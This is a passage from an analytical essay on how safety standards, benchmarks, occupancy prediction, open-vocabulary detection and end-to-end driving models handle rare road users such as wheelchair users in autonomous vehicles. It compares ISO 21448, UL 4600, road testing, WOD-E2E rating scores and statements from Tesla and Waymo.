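ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken. These hazards can come from limits in a system's performance or gaps in its specification. A detector that often misses wheelchair users despite having a class for them has a performance problem. If the specification never required the detector to report them, the specification is insufficient. Developers who follow the standard look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, including ones they don't yet know about. A faulty category therefore falls within the standard's scope, even if every label follows the labeling guideline.

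ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for developers to derive dataset requirements from the system's safety requirements and to analyse how shortcomings in the data could lead to harm. A developer who follows this guidance carefully has to justify leaving a kind of road user out of the labels. But developers still choose the classes, and a dataset can meet all its requirements even if those requirements omit wheelchair users.

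UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument must cover the set of categories used in perception, which the standard calls an ontology. This requirement comes closest to a direct check of the class list. However, UL 4600 doesn't set a minimum score for each kind of road user, so the outcome depends on the quality of the argument and on who assesses it.

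All three allow a company to write a careful justification for a bad category. They are still useful because an assessor can challenge a written justification, whereas a benchmark can map 23 classes to ten without giving one.

### Whether road testing fills the gap

An engineer might reply that this matters little because nobody approves a self-driving car on its nuScenes score. Companies also test their cars on public roads, where objects aren't limited to a class list. Failing to brake for a wheelchair user is a failure there, however a dataset labels that person. Interventions by safety drivers, complaints from other road users and crash investigations can reveal such failures. Waymo's recalls over school buses and a towed pickup came from this kind of evidence.

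Benchmark scores are only part of the safety case. Fong and colleagues write that rare situations now cause most accidents involving autonomous driving, and they want future datasets to concentrate on those situations. A team can use reports from the road to identify them.

Road testing takes a great deal of driving to measure how often a car fails with rare objects. If a car handles *n* independent encounters without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Suppose a test car meets a wheelchair user in its path once every 10,000 kilometres. After a million kilometres without a failure, the team has 100 encounters, and the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 30 million kilometres. Large fleets can drive that far, but a software update may change the behaviour measured in earlier driving.

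The team also has to know how many wheelchair users the car encountered. A count from the perception log includes only the people the software reported as wheelchair users. Someone the detector missed, who waited at the kerb until the car had passed, leaves no entry. For an accurate count, people or other software have to search the recordings for wheelchair users.

Experience on the road doesn't always lead to a correction. Uber's safety drivers had reported people crossing away from crosswalks before the crash in Tempe, but the software still could not assign those pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. Road testing also exposes the public to the failure while the company is looking for it. A team that already has 503 labelled boxes of wheelchair users can test the model on them before the car drives anywhere.

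## Driving systems without a fixed class list

The problems described so far arise when a detector reports classes from a list and a planner acts on them. Many newer systems instead predict which parts of the space around the car are occupied, find objects from a text description, or turn camera images directly into a path. Their developers could fairly object that a faulty class list is a problem of older designs.

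### Marking space as filled

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes called voxels. A model predicts whether each voxel is free or filled and, if filled, by what. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two benchmarks for this task, built from the nuScenes and Waymo recordings. The benchmarks put objects outside the listed classes, such as rubbish bins, into a class called "general objects".

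A detector is trained to output *g*(*k*) for an object of kind *k*, and *g*(*k*) can be void or background. In occupancy prediction, *g* still determines the class of a filled voxel, but lidar points largely determine whether the voxel counts as filled. A mattress on the road returns lidar points like any other object, so training pushes the model to report that something is there. This removes the main reason detectors learn to ignore unlabelled objects.

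The labels still affect which voxels count as filled. One lidar scan leaves gaps, so Tian and colleagues combined points from many frames, using each moving object's labelled box to line them up. A running animal without a box therefore comes out blurred. Their software then followed a ray from the camera through each pixel and cleared any filled voxels in front of the first one whose class matched the pixel's label. This trimmed objects that noise had made too large, and the match between voxels and image labels improved from 43.6 to 58.5 out of 100. But if annotators had labelled a mattress's pixels as road, this step would also remove the mattress.

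The road fills voxels too, so a planner must distinguish the filled voxels a car can drive on from those it can't. In nuScenes, the class "drivable surface" provides this information. It is one of seven classes for surfaces and surroundings that Fong and colleagues describe in a later extension of the dataset. The voxels in Occ3D-nuScenes measure 40 centimetres on each side, and the lowest layer starts at a height of minus one metre. If the road is at height zero, the voxel that contains its surface extends 20 centimetres above it. A plank or a thin mattress on the road shares that voxel, which can have only one label. If that label is "drivable surface", the grid doesn't show the object. The grid's position therefore in effect sets a minimum height for obstacles, which no guideline specifies.

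Smaller voxels would reduce this problem, but cutting the side from 40 to 5 centimetres increases their number from 640,000 to about 328 million. Scores also look worse with smaller voxels, because small position errors matter more on a fine grid. *An Instance-Centric Panoptic Occupancy Prediction Benchmark for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an overlap score of 15.2 with 5-centimetre voxels and 32.6 with 50-centimetre ones on the CarlaOcc dataset. Coverage also differs between benchmarks. *SDGOCC* (2025) notes that Occ3D-nuScenes extends 40 metres from the car and SurroundOcc, which uses the same recordings, extends 50. Both distances are shorter than the roughly 60 metres a car needs to stop from 80 km/h.

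Results on general objects have been poor. Tian and colleagues' camera-based model had an intersection over union of 8.1 for general objects and 42.2 for cars on nuScenes, and 6.3 for general objects and 28.1 for vehicles on Waymo. Size explains part of the gap, since pedestrians on Waymo scored only 8.2. The metric also counts a voxel as wrong if the model correctly marks it as filled but gives it the wrong class, an error that makes no difference to a planner that brakes for anything solid. Researchers would have to ignore class and score only whether the model marks voxels as filled or free to find out whether it detected general objects at all.

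Averaging over classes also means that a class again needs a minimum count to be scored. *CVT-Occ* (2024) leaves motorcycles out of its mean score on the Waymo version because they fill too few voxels.

A planner can't determine from occupancy alone how bad it would be to hit something, so it still needs a class or a damage score to treat a plastic bag differently from a post.

### Finding objects from words

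Open-vocabulary detectors, such as the OWLv2 model suggested above for audits, find whatever fits a phrase, so a new class needs no new labels. But a word's everyday meaning may differ from a dataset's definition. In nuScenes, for example, the box for a bicycle includes its rider.

*Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested several of these models on nuImages, a collection of street images that uses the nuScenes classes. Without any examples from the dataset, GroundingDINO had a mean average precision of 11.4 overall and 3.4 on the rarest classes. RegionCLIP was given the correct boxes and only had to name what was in them. It scored 26.4 overall but 3.9 on the rarest classes, so failure to locate objects does not fully explain the low scores on rare classes.

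*AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) tested whether software could learn the nuScenes class definitions from the dataset's annotation guideline. Its benchmark, originally called AnnoGuide, provides roughly what a new annotator would get: written definitions of 18 classes and four to eight example images for each. The software must draw cuboids in lidar data without training on any labelled cuboids. The best method finds objects in the camera images, picks out the matching lidar points, and uses a general AI model to estimate each object's size and heading. It reached a mean average precision of 25.4, compared with 12.1 for the best earlier method. CenterPoint, trained on human-drawn cuboids from Argoverse 2, scored 3.6 on the same test, mainly because the two datasets used different lidars.

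The next table compares average precision for four kinds of pedestrian. The first column of scores repeats the results for CenterPoint trained on the full nuScenes labels. The other two columns come from an earlier stage of the guideline method.

| Class | Full nuScenes labels | Class name as prompt | Refined prompt and example images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.3 | 54.4 | 58.8 |
| Construction worker | 22.2 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
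| Police officer | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Child | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

Full labels greatly improved detection of adults. For the rarer classes, a definition and a few example images did at least as well as hundreds or thousands of labelled boxes, though neither approach reliably detected children as a separate class. The guideline method also avoids treating unlabelled objects as background. Each example image has labels for only one class, so Ma, Hua and Kong didn't penalize the detector for reporting other classes in it.

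These systems introduce a new choice, the wording of the prompt. For each class, an AI model suggested five terms, and the researchers kept the term or combination with the highest precision on 570 hand-labelled frames. "Child" became "single little short youth children", and "debris" became "debris, full trash bags". Choosing by precision favours wording that causes few false alarms over wording that finds more objects, which is a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. The new debris prompt leaves out mattresses and branches, and the class still scored only 0.1. The nuScenes definition depends on whether a car could safely drive over the object, which a search for rubbish bags doesn't test.

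Some of the answers this benchmark counts as errors are reasonable. When bicycles stand close together, the guideline calls for one box around the group. The detector drew a box around each bicycle, and the benchmark counted these as false positives. This fairly tests whether software follows the guideline, but a planner could use either the group box or the individual boxes.

Researchers also often test open-vocabulary models on fixed class lists. *LegoOcc++* (2026) describes an occupancy model that gets its classes from open-vocabulary software and trains without occupancy labels. Its score on Occ3D-nuScenes covers 15 of the dataset's 17 fixed categories. This score can't measure how well the model responds to terms outside that list, such as "wheelchair" or "dog".

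A guideline can be followed only if it is available, and Chang (2023) notes in *Thinking Like an Annotator* that few datasets publish their labelling instructions. The paper presents a method that reconstructs them from the labels by choosing typical images and a text description for each class. This could help outsiders work out an unpublished definition, but it recovers what annotators did, including their mistakes.

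### From sensors to a path

An end-to-end model takes in sensor data and outputs a path for the car. In the simplest version, engineers train it to imitate recorded driving, and a common measure of its error is the average distance between the two paths:

$$ADE = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{\tau}_t - \tau_t \rVert$$

Here *τ*ₜ is the car's recorded position at time *t*, and *τ̂*ₜ is the model's prediction. The formula contains no classes. An object affects training to the extent that the recorded driver slowed down or steered because of it, so a model can learn to avoid a mattress that no annotator labelled.

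Rare objects still have little influence on a model's average error. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving for rare and difficult situations and found that only about 0.03% of it qualified. If a model's path is three metres off in those situations and perfect everywhere else, its average error across all that driving is less than a millimetre.

Xu and colleagues built a dataset of 4,021 rare situations, each tagged with one of 11 types, such as "construction", "cyclists" or "foreign object debris". Most of the rules for finding these situations rely on automatic labels, including those from a 3D detector, so a situation that the detector misses may never enter the dataset. The team also used Google's Gemini model to search for particular rare objects, but someone had to choose which ones. The rule for debris covers objects that could damage the car,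 so it also depends on a judgement of danger.

People then rate possible paths in each situation. An annotator picks the moment when the car has to make a decision, and a model generates up to 64 paths from that point. Software narrows these to about a dozen, and raters choose three of those. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters take off two points for a safety problem, a broken traffic law or a late reaction, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving, which includes overreacting to "distant or irrelevant agents".

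These deductions are a value specification. A near miss loses as many points as a minor traffic violation, or as unnecessary braking and an inefficient route combined. In the pram example, a missed pram was 99 times as bad as unnecessary braking, but here a near miss is twice as bad. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults at once, so a serious collision would probably lose more than two points, though the rater decides how many more.

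If a model's path stays close enough to one of the three rated paths, it gets that path's score. Further away, the score falls quickly, but never below 4. At 11 metres per second or more, the model's path can differ from the rated path by up to 4 metres along the direction of travel after three seconds, and 7.2 metres after five. Suppose the best path scores 10 and stops three metres short of a pedestrian. A path that ends four metres further on also scores 10, although it would hit the pedestrian. A path far from all three rated paths scores 4, whether it is a harmless wrong turn or a crash.

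The ratings cover obstacles that are hard to enclose in a bounding box. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds on the road, where a rater can see that a path goes through the flock. Ratings also measure something different from imitation, since the rating score and the average distance error agreed only loosely across 19 models submitted to the benchmark.

Developers have also started training models on the ratings, which makes the two-point and one-point deductions part of the reward function. Poutine, the highest-scoring of the six models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, used the rating score as its reward in reinforcement learning and reached 7.99. AutoVLA used distance error instead and reached 7.56, though the two models also differed in training data and prompts.

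### Labels for reasons

Some recent datasets also label why a car did something. For the Nu-X labels described in *Hint-AD* (2024), five annotators spent 126 hours watching nuScenes recordings and writing down each manoeuvre and its "potential reasons", which they had to infer from what they saw.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, criticizes earlier labels of this kind for giving vague advice to be cautious, naming superficial causes such as sunny weather, and sometimes citing events that hadn't happened yet when the driver made the decision. NVIDIA's labels instead link a specific driving decision to something visible in the scene. A model trained to give such reasons planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than one trained only on paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters in simulation. These results are good evidence that the labels improve driving,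 but they don't show that the stated reasons are the real causes of the model's decisions.

A list of actions partly replaces the list of objects. NVIDIA scores a later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, on a fixed set of "meta-actions" such as yielding, stopping and changing lanes. The model can also write reason labels for new recordings and draw boxes around the objects it refers to. Another AI model compared these labels with experts' labels on 8,000 clips and scored their similarity at 0.652. *WorkDrive* (2026) applies reason labels to roadworks.

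Reason labels also sort objects by whether they matter. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish "active" elements, which influence the car's current decision, from "dormant" ones, which are visible but don't. This distinction is closer to what a planner needs than a class is, since the same parked van can be dormant on an empty street and active when a child may step out from behind it. But if annotators work backwards from what the driver did, they will label anything the driver overlooked as dormant, and a model trained on those labels could learn to overlook it too.

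### What companies say they use

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in an October 2025 talk that the company gave up its modular design because "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Tesla's model can still output objects, signs and occupied space. According to Sawyer Merritt's summary of the talk, these outputs help with debugging but don't drive the car.

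Waymo uses object outputs more extensively. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges during training. The model also produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements, which Waymo uses to check planned paths, run simulations and provide feedback in training. In the conference talk *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) still showed objects among the model's intermediate outputs.

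Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that large models let "the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". But Waymo rejects a purely end-to-end system as a black box. A separate layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and a model called the Critic looks for dangerous, illegal or uncomfortable driving.

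Testing is another reason for a driving system to represent objects explicitly. Understanding AI explains that if engineers know what is in a scene, they can check whether Waymo's perception module finds everything it should. They must first decide what it should find. Wayve, a start-up that promotes a single end-to-end model, also includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram, but has published little about how it works.

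These statements suggest that explicit object types control less of the driving than they once did, but that companies still use them for testing and, at Waymo, for training. The statements don't show which types are on the lists or whether the checks cover wheelchair users.

### Whether the choice has moved or become smaller

On one view, these designs only move the choice of what matters to places where it is harder to find. The nuScenes mapping publicly lists wheelchair users as void. An end-to-end model has no such list to check, and it may respond weakly to wheelchair users because few appear in its training clips or because the recorded drivers rarely had to react to them. People still chose the clips, search rules and deductions, but companies seldom publish these for their own cars.

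The other view is that the choice has become smaller and easier to correct. An engineer can change a prompt in minutes, whereas a new class requires a new guideline and new labels. Five rating criteria fit on one page, and they concern outcomes such as collisions and delays, which people can debate without knowing about lidar. If raters record each fault separately, engineers can change the deductions and recalculate the scores without repeating the ratings. Some distinctions were also never practical as classes, such as whether an animal on the road means to cross or stay put, an example Teslarati attributes to Elluswamy.

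The second view is convincing about whether a car can notice an unlisted object. Occupancy prediction includes such objects in its training target, and open-vocabulary detectors can search for them by name, though their scores are still low. The view is less convincing about how much each object should matter. A planner that receives only filled voxels cannot prioritize a person over a bag, and a model trained on ratings learns the raters' trade-off between danger and delay.

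Engineers can test any of these designs for unequal treatment without looking inside the model. They could use a simulator where other road users react to the car, place an adult pedestrian in the car's path, then replace the adult with a wheelchair user at the same position and speed and compare how early the car brakes. They could repeat this with a child, a pram or a dog. The test doesn't require the model to output classes, but someone has to decide which substitutions to try and how large a difference in braking is acceptable.
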